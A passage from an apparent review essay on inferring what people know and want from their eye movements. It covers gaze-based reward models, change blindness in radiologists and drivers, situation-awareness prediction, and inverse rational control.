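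The resemblance to human reading may not matter much. When Lee and colleagues used the same spread in both directions, accuracy on OASST1 was 74.2%, a difference of 0.6 points, which is well within the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the model learned to spread reading time further to the left than to the right, the opposite of what readers do. A simpler explanation is that the predicted reading times are noisy and averaging over neighbouring words smooths out the noise. The results also varied much less from run to run after the change, which fits this explanation.

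The largest gain came on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.2%. The ratings in that dataset come from an AI model, which has no eye movements, so the predicted reading times didn't add information about what the rater saw.

A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately should help to train a better language model, but few researchers have checked. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used predicted gaze both in the reward model and to divide the reward for a whole reply among its words. Training needed fewer steps, and the final performance was the same or slightly better. Bondar (2025) adds a loss based on eye-tracking data to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

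### Recording the people who judge

Recording raters' eye movements would provide evidence that calculations from the text cannot replace. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they judged replies from OASST1, and found that they read the replies they preferred differently from the ones they didn't. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports a similar link between gaze and preference in people comparing images.

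This could simply mean that people look longer at what they like, in which case gaze would help predict a choice that the rater is about to state anyway. A more interesting use would be to find out which parts of a reply she based her choice on. Someone who prefers a reply with a serious error in its last paragraph may not mind the error, or she may have stopped reading before she got there. A reward model trained on her choice alone has no information about which of these happened, and may learn that such errors are acceptable.

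Researchers are starting to collect data that could separate these cases. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system in which people chat with language models and rate the replies. About ten times a second, the system records where the user's gaze and mouse are and which character of the text each one points to. Long replies don't fit in the box, so the user has to scroll to read them in full. If she never scrolls to the last paragraph, a learner with this record would have good reason not to treat her rating as approval of that paragraph.

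## Can people look without seeing, or see without looking?

A rater may scroll to the last paragraph of a reply, run her eyes over the error there, and still miss it. The driver whose eyes land on the feet beneath the van may miss them too. Psychologists study such failures by changing something in front of people, or adding something odd, and checking whether they notice. Missing a change is called change blindness, and missing something in plain view while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness.

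### Bricks that change in the hand

In *What you see is what you need*, Triesch, Ballard and colleagues (2003) asked 59 students to sort virtual bricks. Each student wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker. They gripped the bricks through two devices that pushed back on the thumb and finger, so the bricks felt solid. The bricks were either 8 cm or 10 cm tall, a difference that was easy to see.

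On one move in ten, the software changed a brick's height while the student was carrying it to a conveyor belt. Her eyes usually jumped from the brick to the belts at about that moment, which hid the change as it happened. She held the brick by its front and back, so she couldn't feel the change either. The researchers didn't tell students that bricks might change. They said only that they had just updated the software, and asked students to report anything unusual.

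| Sorting rule | When height mattered | Students who reported no changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take bricks from front to back and put them all on the near belt | Never | 88% |
| Take tall bricks first and put them all on the near belt | Picking up | 45% |
| Take tall bricks first, with tall ones for the near belt and short ones for the far belt | Picking up and putting down | 5% |

Some students had noticed changes but thought them irrelevant. In a questionnaire afterwards, 53%, 27% and 5% said they had noticed none.

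Where the students looked doesn't explain these differences. All three groups were looking in much the same places when a brick changed, and they spent about the same amount of time looking at bricks while putting them down. Some students missed a change even while their eyes were following the brick. After a student noticed a change, she looked at the brick for about a third of a second longer. An unusually long look might give a learner some evidence of surprise, but an ordinary look at a changed brick didn't show that the student knew about the change.

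Triesch and colleagues suggest that people take in only what they need for the current step of a task, though they acknowledge that more complicated rules might instead make people more alert in general. If the first explanation is right, the take-in rate depends on what the person is trying to do, which is what the learner wants to infer, so the learner can't measure the rate once and treat it as fixed. A driver who cares little about pedestrians may be less likely to notice their feet even when she looks straight at them.

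### Sorting by the old colour

In *Task Demands Control Acquisition and Storage of Visual Information* (Droll, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2005), 72 participants sorted virtual bricks that varied in colour, width, height and stripes. One sign showed which kind of brick to pick up. After the participant had lifted the brick, a second sign showed which belt it belonged on. The researchers warned participants that bricks might change and told them to drop any changed brick into a virtual bin.

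In the simpler version of the task, both steps depended on one feature. Participants caught 37% of the changes to that feature and 18% of the changes to the other three. They hardly ever reported a change that hadn't happened.

How participants sorted bricks after missing a change shows more about what they believed. Suppose a red brick turns blue on the way to the belts and the participant doesn't notice. She would sort it as blue if she had forgotten its colour and had to look again, but as red if she remembered it as red and took in nothing new. Participants mostly sorted by the old feature. They missed 78 changes to the feature that mattered, and sorted by the new feature in only six of those cases. In a harder version, in which participants used one feature to choose a brick and another to decide where to put it, they sorted by the new feature in 16 of 66 cases.

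Participants had plenty of time to see the new feature. The tracker recorded looks at the brick after 78% of changes, for an average total of 955 milliseconds. (That average seems to include changes that participants noticed, when they may have looked for longer.) If a participant missed a change, a gaze record would show her looking at a blue brick and then putting it where red bricks go. A learner that assumed she knew the brick was blue would conclude that she had misunderstood the rule or wanted blue bricks on that belt. In fact, she was following the rule but still believed the brick was red.

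These detection rates don't apply directly to real traffic. The software made each change during an eye movement, and objects in traffic rarely change colour at that moment. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that motion and changes in light usually protect drivers from change blindness. But when researchers removed those cues, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even after being told to look for them.

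### A gorilla in a lung scan

People can also miss an object that has been there all along. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The scans averaged ten nodules each, and the last also included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Radiologists scroll through a scan one slice at a time. According to National Geographic, the gorilla faded in and out over five consecutive slices out of 239.

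Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't see the gorilla in the scan. They had scrolled past it more than four times on average, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports, and most of those who missed it had looked right at it. When the researchers showed them the scan again, all of them saw the gorilla, so it wasn't too faint or small to see.

Skill does not reliably prevent people from missing what they look at. The radiologists did a little better than 25 untrained people, all of whom missed the gorilla. But when Robson and Tangen (2023) hid gorillas in fingerprints for *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. Robson and Tangen think the analysts had learned to filter out whatever doesn't help them compare prints. Researchers prefer skilled demonstrators, who may likewise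 be unusually prone to miss things outside the task.

A gorilla has no bearing on a cancer diagnosis, but people also miss things that matter to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and others in which people saw pictures of roads for a second and a half and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing beside it. Some of those who missed the person may never have looked at them, since a second and a half allows only a handful of fixations. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, reports that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can become less likely to find the next. If something similar happens on the road, a driver who has just spotted the feet may be more likely to overlook the cyclist.

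### Drivers who looked and pulled out

Drivers sometimes look towards another vehicle and drive into its path anyway, which crash investigators call a "looked but failed to see" error. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say these errors cause many accidents, particularly at T-junctions, where drivers pull out in front of motorcycles, bicycles or other cars. A motorcycle is especially easy to miss because it is narrow and blends into a background of signposts, road markings and trees.

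Some of these drivers may have seen the motorcycle and then forgotten it. *The 'saw but forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three driving-simulator experiments. The researchers' university, Nottingham, reports that on up to 15% of occasions drivers looked at an approaching vehicle but failed to recall it seconds later, and that they were about five times as likely to forget a motorcycle as a car.

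A driver who never registered the motorcycle would give the same answer as one who forgot it. But how long drivers had looked at the vehicle made no apparent difference to whether they reported it, while where they looked next and how much time passed before they pulled out did matter. This fits forgetting better than a failure to notice. Chapman, Orhan and Moore (2023), in *Short term memory and peripheral vision at junctions*, have since proposed a model of how such memories fail. If the forgetting explanation is right, a learner needs to estimate how quickly a driver forgets as well as how much she takes in, and can't assume that a longer look means a more secure belief.

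A driver may also miss things because she is thinking about something else. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite studies of drivers who missed hazards while talking to a passenger, or who "zoned out" on a familiar road. More recent work suggests that mental load worsens detection across the whole visual field, including where the driver is looking, and not only at the edges, as researchers used to think. An eye tracker would then record her eyes on the road while she took in less from it. Researchers who discard distracted demonstrations, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did, could not find all of them by checking gaze.

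### Knowing about things without looking at them

Gaze records can also understate what people know. In the experiment by Droll and colleagues, participants who had just read the second sign looked next at a conveyor belt, without looking back at the brick, about 80% of the time in the simpler task and 70% in the harder one. Yet they chose the wrong brick or the wrong belt in fewer than 1% of ordinary trials. The brick was often close enough to the gaze point for them to see it without looking directly at it, but they tended to sort changed bricks by the old feature, which suggests that they were relying mostly on memory.

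Peripheral vision covers everything outside the central few degrees, which is more than 95% of the visual field. It picks up movement well but fine detail poorly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of a driver who can tell from the corner of her eye that a group of pedestrians is waiting at the kerb, and which way they are facing, but can't tell one from another. This difficulty with closely spaced objects is called crowding. A driver can also recognize a sign with a distinctive shape far from where she is looking, but she may confuse signs that share a shape and differ only in their pictures or text.

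Experienced drivers can stay in their lane using only peripheral vision, but they then react slowly when the car ahead brakes. Drivers in general miss more targets the farther the targets are from where they are looking.

The useful field of view, a common estimate of how much a person can use in one fixation, is a circle about 30 degrees across. For a driver looking at a point thirty metres ahead, it extends about eight metres to either side, far enough to include a van at the kerb. Later researchers have considered a circle of 70 degrees. Neither is a sharp boundary, because what a person notices also depends on the object. Shoes in the shadow of the van are small and still, so the driver probably wouldn't notice them without looking at them. Someone stepping out from behind the van is larger and moving, and the driver might brake before looking at them.

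She may also know about the pedestrian without seeing him. She could hear a shout, remember passing a school, or infer from the brake lights ahead that somebody is crossing.

### What a gaze mask gets wrong

A learner that treats the bright regions of a gaze mask as known to the driver and the dark regions as unknown is using the mask as a model of her beliefs. That model is correct only if she knows everything she has looked at and nothing else. The radiologists are counterexamples to the first condition, and the brick sorters who didn't need a second look are counterexamples to the second.

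The mask also reduces the weight of past looks too quickly. In the Atari masks that Banayeeanzade and colleagues made, a look from one second ago has less than 3% of the weight of a current one. Psychologists put the span of short-term memory at up to 18 seconds. A driver who checked her mirror three seconds ago probably still knows about the lorry behind her, but a mask built this way would be almost completely dark at the mirror. If the weights fell more slowly, the mask would show the lorry, but it would also show the motorcycle that she looked at and forgot.

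A policy may tolerate these errors, since the network can still use a dark region if that improves its predictions enough. They do more damage to an inferred reward. A learner that treats the mask as a record of what the driver saw will conclude that she ignored feet she looked at but didn't notice. If she braked for someone she saw from the corner of her eye, it may attribute the braking to a preference for low speeds.

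A better approach would give each object two probabilities, one that the driver knows about it if she has looked at it and one that she knows about it if she hasn't. Both would have to vary with the kind of object, the task and the time since the last look. Estimating them requires evidence of what she knew other than her gaze.

### Stopping the scene and asking

One way to get that evidence is to ask participants, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1988. She defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the objects in it and asks the participant about the situation, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer what the participant perceived from where she looked.

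Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, used SAGAT data from 44 people at a driving simulator. Each person watched driving videos and moved a steering wheel and pedals to match. At eight junctions the video paused, and an empty version of the scene appeared with numbered positions. The participant then had to match the missing pedestrians or vehicles to the numbers. With 28 target objects, there were 1,232 answers (44 × 28). In 55.8% of them, the participant showed no awareness of the object.

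SAGAT results can also misrepresent what a participant perceived. A participant can guess the right number, or forget an object between the pause and the question. If an object crosses from one numbered area into the next just before the pause, a nearly correct memory can produce a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues gave their model a feature that marks such crossings, so part of what the model predicts is an effect of the test's design. People who expect a quiz may also watch the road differently. Droll and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with telling participants to look for changes.

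The position test also covers only the first part of Endsley's definition. A driver can correctly remember a pedestrian at position 3 without expecting him to cross, and whether she brakes depends on whether she expects him to.

### How well gaze predicts the answers

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting each answer from the ten seconds before the pause. They trained their models on seven junctions at a time and tested them on the eighth.

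| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always predicting "not aware" | 55.8% |
| Simple fixation rule | 54.9% |
| Trained fixation detector | 64.4% |
| Gaze distance and object position | 62.0% |
| The same, plus object properties | 69.9% |
| The same, plus central and peripheral vision | 71.5% |
| The same, plus a memory limit | 72.4% |

The simple rule predicts that a person is aware of an object if her gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 milliseconds. Inferring awareness from fixation alone in this way did slightly worse than always predicting "not aware".

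Gaze still contains some evidence of awareness, but a fixed cut-off borrowed from laboratory studies makes poor use of it. When the researchers varied the rule's thresholds, the area under the curve was about 0.71, compared with about 0.77 for the best models. This area is the chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen object that somebody knew about than to one that somebody didn't, and guessing would give 0.5.

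Properties of the objects give the largest improvement in the table, 7.9 points. These include whether an object is a pedestrian or a vehicle, how much it stands out from the background, how fast it is moving and whether its path crosses the car's.

Zhu and colleagues represented peripheral vision with four circles around the gaze point, with radii from 2.5 to 15 degrees. For each circle, they measured how long an object had spent inside it, how long ago the object was last inside, and the object's average distance from the gaze point. These measurements added 1.6 points when the model also included the object properties, but only 0.3 without them.

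The memory limit uses a first model to rank the objects in a scene by how likely the driver is to know about them. A second model then receives the number

M = tanh(R − N)

where R is the object's rank and N is the assumed capacity of short-term memory. M is close to −1 for objects well inside the limit and close to 1 for those well outside it. The best value of N was seven, which Zhu and colleagues connect with a famous 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. This is thin evidence for a memory limit. The scenes contained only 7.5 objects on average, so a limit of seven would usually exclude few of them. The gain of 0.9 points amounts to about 11 answers out of 1,232, and the area under the curve fell slightly, from 0.768 to 0.762.

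The best model still gets 27.6% of the answers wrong, compared with 44.2% for always predicting "not aware", a 38% reduction in errors. This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose some of the model's settings to maximize accuracy on the test data, and eight junctions are a small sample of traffic.

A bigger concern for a learner is that the model may explain little of the variation between drivers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that awareness depends strongly on the object and only weakly on the driver. Object properties are the same for everyone who faces the same scene, so a model could get much of its accuracy by learning that most people notice a pedestrian crossing in front of them and few notice a parked car. To judge whether this driver saw the feet, the learner needs the part that differs between drivers. The comparison doesn't include a model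 that uses object properties without gaze, so it can't show how much her eye movements contributed.

### Estimating awareness without asking

Researchers can't pause a drive on a real road to ask questions, so some have tried to measure the driver's awareness from gaze instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving through Eye Tracking* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection. Fourteen people each drove a virtual route four times, trying to hold 40 km/h. The combined score had a correlation of 0.69 with driving performance, measured by how little the driver accelerated.

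This is a reasonable way to predict smooth driving, but Jiang and colleagues never checked the scores against what the drivers knew, and the route had no pedestrians or traffic lights for them to notice. The perception score multiplies the number of separate looks at objects per recorded gaze point by the average number of gaze points in a look. The number of looks cancels out, so the score is only the share of gaze points that fall on any object, and a driver who stared at a building for the whole drive would get the maximum score.

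In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) try to estimate "attended awareness", the parts of a scene that a person has attended to recently and probably still knows about. They showed driving videos from DR(eye)VE to 23 people, who watched for hazards as if supervising a self-driving car. In some sessions, the researchers imitated different kinds of distraction by blurring the video, turning it upside down or adding text for the viewers to read.

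Their network takes the video and a noisy gaze record and produces a map M, which gives a value between 0 and 1 for each place x at each time t. During training, one term pushes M towards 1 wherever the gaze lands. Another makes awareness fade:

M(x, t + 1) ≈ (1 − ε) · M(x, t)

where ε sets the rate of forgetting. A further term moves awareness along with objects as they move through the picture, and another keeps its total roughly constant, so that becoming aware of one thing tends to cost awareness of something else. This improves on an ordinary gaze mask, since the car ahead can stay in the map for a while after the viewer looks away. But the first term builds in the assumption that the radiologists' gorilla contradicts.

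The network also needs examples of awareness to learn from. Gopinath and colleagues got these from annotators instead of questioning the viewers. The annotators watched about 54,000 clips of roughly ten seconds, with circles marking where the viewer was looking. At the end of each clip, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought the viewer was to be aware of a particular spot. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

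The network's mean squared error on held-out clips was about 0.14. A method that spreads each gaze point over nearby pixels and moves it along with the scene had an error of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on how noisy the gaze data were. That method is a very weak comparison, because guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25. If the annotators used all five ratings equally often, this guess would have an error of 0.125, slightly better than the network, but if they used mostly 1 and 5, the network would be clearly better. Gopinath and colleagues say that the ratings covered the range well, but they don't compare the network with a constant guess. When they trained the network without the annotators' ratings, relying on assumptions about gaze and forgetting, the error rose to 0.26.

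Even a perfect score would mean only that the network agreed with the annotators, who relied mainly on the gaze record. An annotator who saw a radiologist's eyes rest on the gorilla would presumably have rated him as fully aware of it.

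## Can beliefs be inferred from gaze and action together?

An eye tracker can show that a driver's gaze crossed the feet beneath the van, but not whether she noticed them. If she then brakes, she probably did. Methods that estimate awareness only from gaze and the scene leave out this evidence. But a driver who just likes going slowly near vans would have braked anyway, so the learner has to infer the driver's belief and reward together to interpret the braking.

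### Solving for both at once

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, describe a four-step method for inferring beliefs from behavior. They designed it for neuroscience, where researchers want to know what an animal believes so that they can look for the belief in its brain. The method assumes that the animal takes the actions that are best according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

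1. Write down a family of candidate models of the task. Each candidate, θ, specifies the rewards and costs, how the animal thinks the world changes, and how reliable it thinks its senses are.
2. Solve the task for each θ, as a POMDP. The solution gives the probability π of each action for any belief the animal might hold.
3. Run the animal's observations through Bayes' rule, using the assumptions in θ, to get the belief bₜ it would have held at each time t.
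4. Choose the θ that makes the recorded actions aₜ most probable, which means maximizing

log L(θ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | bₜ, θ)

The beliefs computed in the third step with the selected θ are the estimate of what the animal believed. Ordinary IRL varies only the rewards and assumes the animal's model of the world is known.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. The penalty is 0.3 of a food reward for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of walking. The animal is wrong about how the boxes work. In the first box, for example, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal believes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. An analyst who assumed the animal knew the true probabilities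 would have to infer the wrong penalties to explain its odd timing. Wu and colleagues report that their method recovered both the mistaken assumptions and the penalties.

Solving the task for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues reduced it by dividing the belief about each box into a few levels, since an animal can hardly tell 70% confidence from 80%. This doesn't work well for continuous movement, such as steering. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, instead train one neural network on many randomly chosen candidates to approximate the best action for any θ and belief. They then adjust θ step by step to fit the recorded actions. In a simulated steering task, the method recovered the agents' parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed, and the estimated beliefs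 closely matched the real ones.

Both tests used simulated agents whose true beliefs were recorded. With a real animal or person, researchers need other evidence to check the estimates against. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) considers brain activity, and eye movements are another candidate.

### Where the records enter the calculation

The third step needs the observations. Wu and colleagues assume that the experimenter has recorded them, which is reasonable if most of the animal's uncertainty comes from the ambiguous colours and little from its own eyesight. Daptardar and colleagues don't have them. Ideally, they say, they would average over every sequence of observations the agent could have received, but as a shortcut they assume that it received the most probable observation given the true state.

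This shortcut would fail for the driver who was checking her mirror. If the feet were in plain view, the most probable observation is that she saw them. A sensor record wouldn't correct the error, because the feet really were in view from her seat. A gaze record might, and neither method includes one, but it could enter the likelihood in two places:

L(θ) = Σₒ Πₜ O(oₜ | sₜ, gₜ, θ) · π(aₜ, gₜ₊₁ | bₜ, θ)

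Here sₜ is the true state and gₜ is where she is looking. The sum runs over every sequence of observations she might have made, and the formula omits factors that are the same for every θ. In the term O, gaze affects what she is likely to have observed. If her eyes were on the mirror, she probably didn't observe the feet, so sequences that include the feet get little weight. Gaze also appears in the term π because, like braking, looking is an action she chooses based on what she believes and wants.

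The ladle study used gaze only to infer what the person wanted, while the awareness models used it only to infer what she knew. A joint method would need to make both inferences, and they can conflict.

### Steering towards a target that has vanished

In at least one experiment, subjects' gaze followed where they believed a hidden target was. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020) had three monkeys and five people steer across a virtual plain with a joystick, a task that Daptardar and colleagues later simulated. The monkeys saw a disc on the ground up to 4 metres away for 0.3 seconds, and the people saw one up to 6 metres away for one second. Both then had to steer to where the disc had been and stop. Small triangles on the ground gave a sense of motion, but each lasted only about a quarter of a second, so none could serve as a landmark. Monkeys got juice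 if they stopped within 0.6 metres of the disc's centre.

Once the subjects started moving, they couldn't see the target and had to estimate its position from their own motion. If their eyes stayed on the invisible target, their gaze would drift downwards and towards the middle of the screen as they approached. The researchers calculated this path for every attempt and compared it with the recorded eye position. The tracking index is the square root of the share of the variation in eye position that the calculated path explains. An index of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the path predicts no better than the average eye position.

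| Part of the attempt | Monkeys | People |
|---|---|---|
| First half-second after the target vanished | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Last half-second before stopping | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The index stayed above chance throughout. But its square, the share of variation in eye position explained by the target's location, fell from about half at the start to about 12% in monkeys and 3% in people by the end. Some decline would be expected even if the eyes followed the belief perfectly, because the calculated path leads to the target's true location, while errors in the subject's estimate build up along the way.

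If the eyes follow the believed location, they should stray further from the true one when the subject is about to stop in the wrong place, and they did. By the end of an attempt, the index was 0.19 higher in monkeys and 0.13 higher in people when the subject stopped close to the target than when she missed it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.14 across attempts between the size of the stopping error and the size of the gaze error, compared with 0.04 when they shuffled attempts with similar target distances. The link is real but weak, since a correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation. Averaged over many attempts, gaze shows that subjects were tracking something in their heads, but a learner couldn't infer much from it about what a subject believed on a single attempt.

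Eyes also follow a moving scene by reflex, which could produce a similar drift. To check this, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues replayed each monkey's session to it without the joystick, giving juice at the same moments. The average index fell from 0.27 during steering to 0.08 during the replay. One monkey's gaze barely changed, and they suggest that it was still doing the task in its head. They also removed 96% of the triangles, which should have weakened a reflex, but the index hardly changed.

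Five more people did the task with a cross drawn over the target. In half of the attempts, the cross stayed at the same place on the screen after the target had gone, and they had to keep looking at it while they steered.

| Correlation between the target and the stopping place | Eyes free | Eyes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Angle | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Keeping their eyes still made people less precise, so eye movements seem to help with the task as well as reflect the belief. Looking towards the goal may make it easier to use the ground to judge one's own motion. Or the eyes may mark the goal's location so that the brain doesn't have to remember it. Some of the lost precision may also have come from the effort of staring at a cross while steering somewhere else.

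### Why gaze worked there

The belief in this task was about a location, which gaze can indicate. A driver's belief that someone is probably behind the van is harder to infer from her gaze, because she would look at the same van whether she put the chance at 20% or 60%.

The experiment also differed from a street in three ways that made gaze easier to interpret. The plain was empty, with nothing else worth looking at and no detail to inspect on the ground where the target had been. Subjects generally looked at the target when it appeared, so they had already seen it. And the researchers set the goal themselves, so they could interpret gaze without inferring the reward.

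Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026), in *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, made the goal less certain by showing monkeys and people two targets, one after the other, and having them steer to one. Subjects sometimes changed their minds, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between how well they remembered a target and how much effort it would take to reach. Eye movements predicted these changes. Gaze can therefore show which of two goals a subject is pursuing as well as where the subject thinks it is, at least when both locations are known and equally uninteresting to look at.

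Gaze serves more purposes when the scene contains useful information. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* reports an experiment in which people moved through virtual mazes to a goal that they saw only briefly. They divided their gaze between the goal's location and the parts of the maze that affected their route to it, and the balance depended on how complicated the maze was. They also looked rapidly along the path they were about to take. A learner that treated every look as a sign of what someone wanted would mistake parts of the route for goals.

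### "This matters" or "I am unsure"

People can usually look at only one thing at a time, so they have to choose. Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, simulated a pedestrian that has to stay on the pavement, avoid obstacles and pick up litter, but can use its gaze for only one of these tasks at a time. Its estimates for the other tasks become less certain until it looks again. The pedestrian looks wherever its uncertainty is likely to lose it the most reward. It therefore doesn't look at something unimportant just because it is uncertain about it, or at something important that it already knows about.

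In *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements in a virtual driving task*, Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow another car and hold a set speed. When the researchers made the participants' own speed fluctuate at random, they watched the speedometer more closely, but only if the instructions gave priority to speed. Johnson and colleagues (2014) then modelled gaze using each task's priority and the driver's uncertainty about it, and the model came close to how people divided their gaze.

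A learner has to run this reasoning backwards. Suppose that braking costs the driver 1 unit of inconvenience, and driving past at full speed when someone is behind the van costs her H units. She thinks someone is there with probability p, and a look would settle the question. If she doesn't look, and pH is less than 1, she does best to drive on, with an expected cost of pH. If she looks, she brakes only when someone is there, with an expected cost of p. The look is therefore worth

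pH − p = p(H − 1)

If she looks longer when a look is worth more, and the learner can infer from this look's length that it was worth 0.2 units to her, then two explanations fit the evidence.

| What the look means | Chance that someone is there (p) | Cost of not stopping (H) | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This matters" | 5% | 5 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 |
| "I am unsure" | 20% | 2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

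The same gaze record could come from a driver who minds endangering a pedestrian five times as much as braking, or from one who minds it only twice as much.

### Learning a reward for looking

Yang and colleagues applied IRL to eye movements in visual search. They trained their model on COCO-Search18, a collection of about 300,000 fixations by ten people searching photographs for 18 kinds of object, such as microwaves and forks. The model starts with a blurred version of the photograph, and each fixation sharpens the region around it. The partly sharpened image is a simple record of what the searcher has been able to make out so far. During training, one network produces sequences of fixations, and a second is trained to distinguish them from human ones. The reward for looking at a place is high when the second network rates the fixation as likely to be human.

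This reward represents how attractive each place is to look at next, given the searcher's target and which parts of the picture she has already seen. It mixes what she wants with what she expects. Someone searching for a computer mouse will probably look near the keyboard, so the reward there will be high, but that is because she believes mice tend to be next to keyboards, not because she values keyboards. If she moved to an office where everyone kept their mouse in a drawer, she would soon look elsewhere, and the learned reward would be wrong even though what she wanted hadn't changed.

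The model's record of what the searcher has made out is also the same for everyone who fixates on the same places in the same order. It assumes that they took in what they looked at, and it doesn't represent what any particular person expected to find. This may not matter for predicting eye movements, but the record lacks most of what the learner needs to infer what a driver believed about the van.

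### Inferring beliefs from where someone walks

People infer beliefs and desires from one another's movements. Bayesian theory of mind models treat this inference as the same kind of calculation as inverse rational control. The observer assumes that a person acts sensibly given her beliefs and desires, and works out which combination of the two best explains what she did.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested such a model with animations of a hungry student. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spaces, and a building initially blocks the student's view of one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck until he can see the other space, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that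 he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. The model makes the same inference, using the student's line of sight to determine when he learned what was there. The detour would make no sense if he could have seen both spaces from the start.

The model's ratings of the student's beliefs and desires closely matched people's ratings, which shows that it is a good account of how observers judge. The match can't show that those judgments are correct, because the student is a cartoon and has no real beliefs or desires to compare them with. Like the robot Leonardo, the model assumes that the student takes in whatever is in his line of sight.

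*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests machines on this problem. It has 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home, and a text supplies some of the information. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table, checks a cabinet and heads for another. The question is whether she wants a wine glass or a cupcake. The answer is the cupcake, because she could have taken the glass. Since the videos come from a simulator, the true goals and beliefs are known.

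More than half of the questions give the machine one of the two unknowns. All 300 questions about beliefs state what the person is looking for, and 75 of the 300 questions about goals state what she believes. The other 225 are closer to the problem of the driver and the van, because the machine has to work out what the person knows before it can tell what she wants. Even these questions assume that she noticed what was in front of her. If Emily had overlooked the wine glass, walking past it would not be evidence of whether she wanted one.

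Jin and colleagues also built a system that turns the video and text into a symbolic description of the scene and the person's actions. A language model trained on household activities then estimates how likely the actions are under each combination of goal and belief. The system did significantly better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which made large and systematic errors. Much stronger models have appeared since that 2024 comparison, so it is a poor guide to how a current system would do.

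### What joint inference has to assume

Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a reward and an internal model together is generally ill-posed, meaning that the data don't single out one answer. It becomes solvable only if the researcher restricts the possible answers in advance, through assumptions about what the person initially believed, how she updates her beliefs, and how consistently she acts on them.

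Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer what someone thinks her actions will do, such as how she expects a video-game spacecraft to respond to the controls. If the data cover only one task and her possible beliefs are unrestricted, anything she does can be explained by supposing that she thought every action would take her straight to the goal. One remedy is to observe her on several tasks with different known goals, since one set of beliefs must then explain all of them. Another is to assume that her beliefs are close to the truth. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that in practice the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

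Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the beliefs together. They point out that a learner can't otherwise distinguish someone who values an outcome highly from someone who is too optimistic about reaching it. Their remedy is a prior that favours candidates in which the person predicts the recorded events well:

P(θ) ∝ exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a))

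Here P̂ is the probability the person supposedly assigned to the next state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum covers all recorded steps. A large λ means the researcher is confident that the person understands her surroundings. Wei and colleagues say only that this approach reduces the ambiguity "to some extent". The researcher also has to choose λ, and a high value would be a poor choice for a driver who is wrong about vans.

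Learners usually assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If a driver gives too little weight to what she sees, such a learner may conclude that she started with a very firm belief. The assumed degree of rationality matters too, because a person can care strongly about something and still choose erratically. Daptardar and colleagues warn that finding the best-fitting model in a family doesn't show that the real agent belongs to that family.

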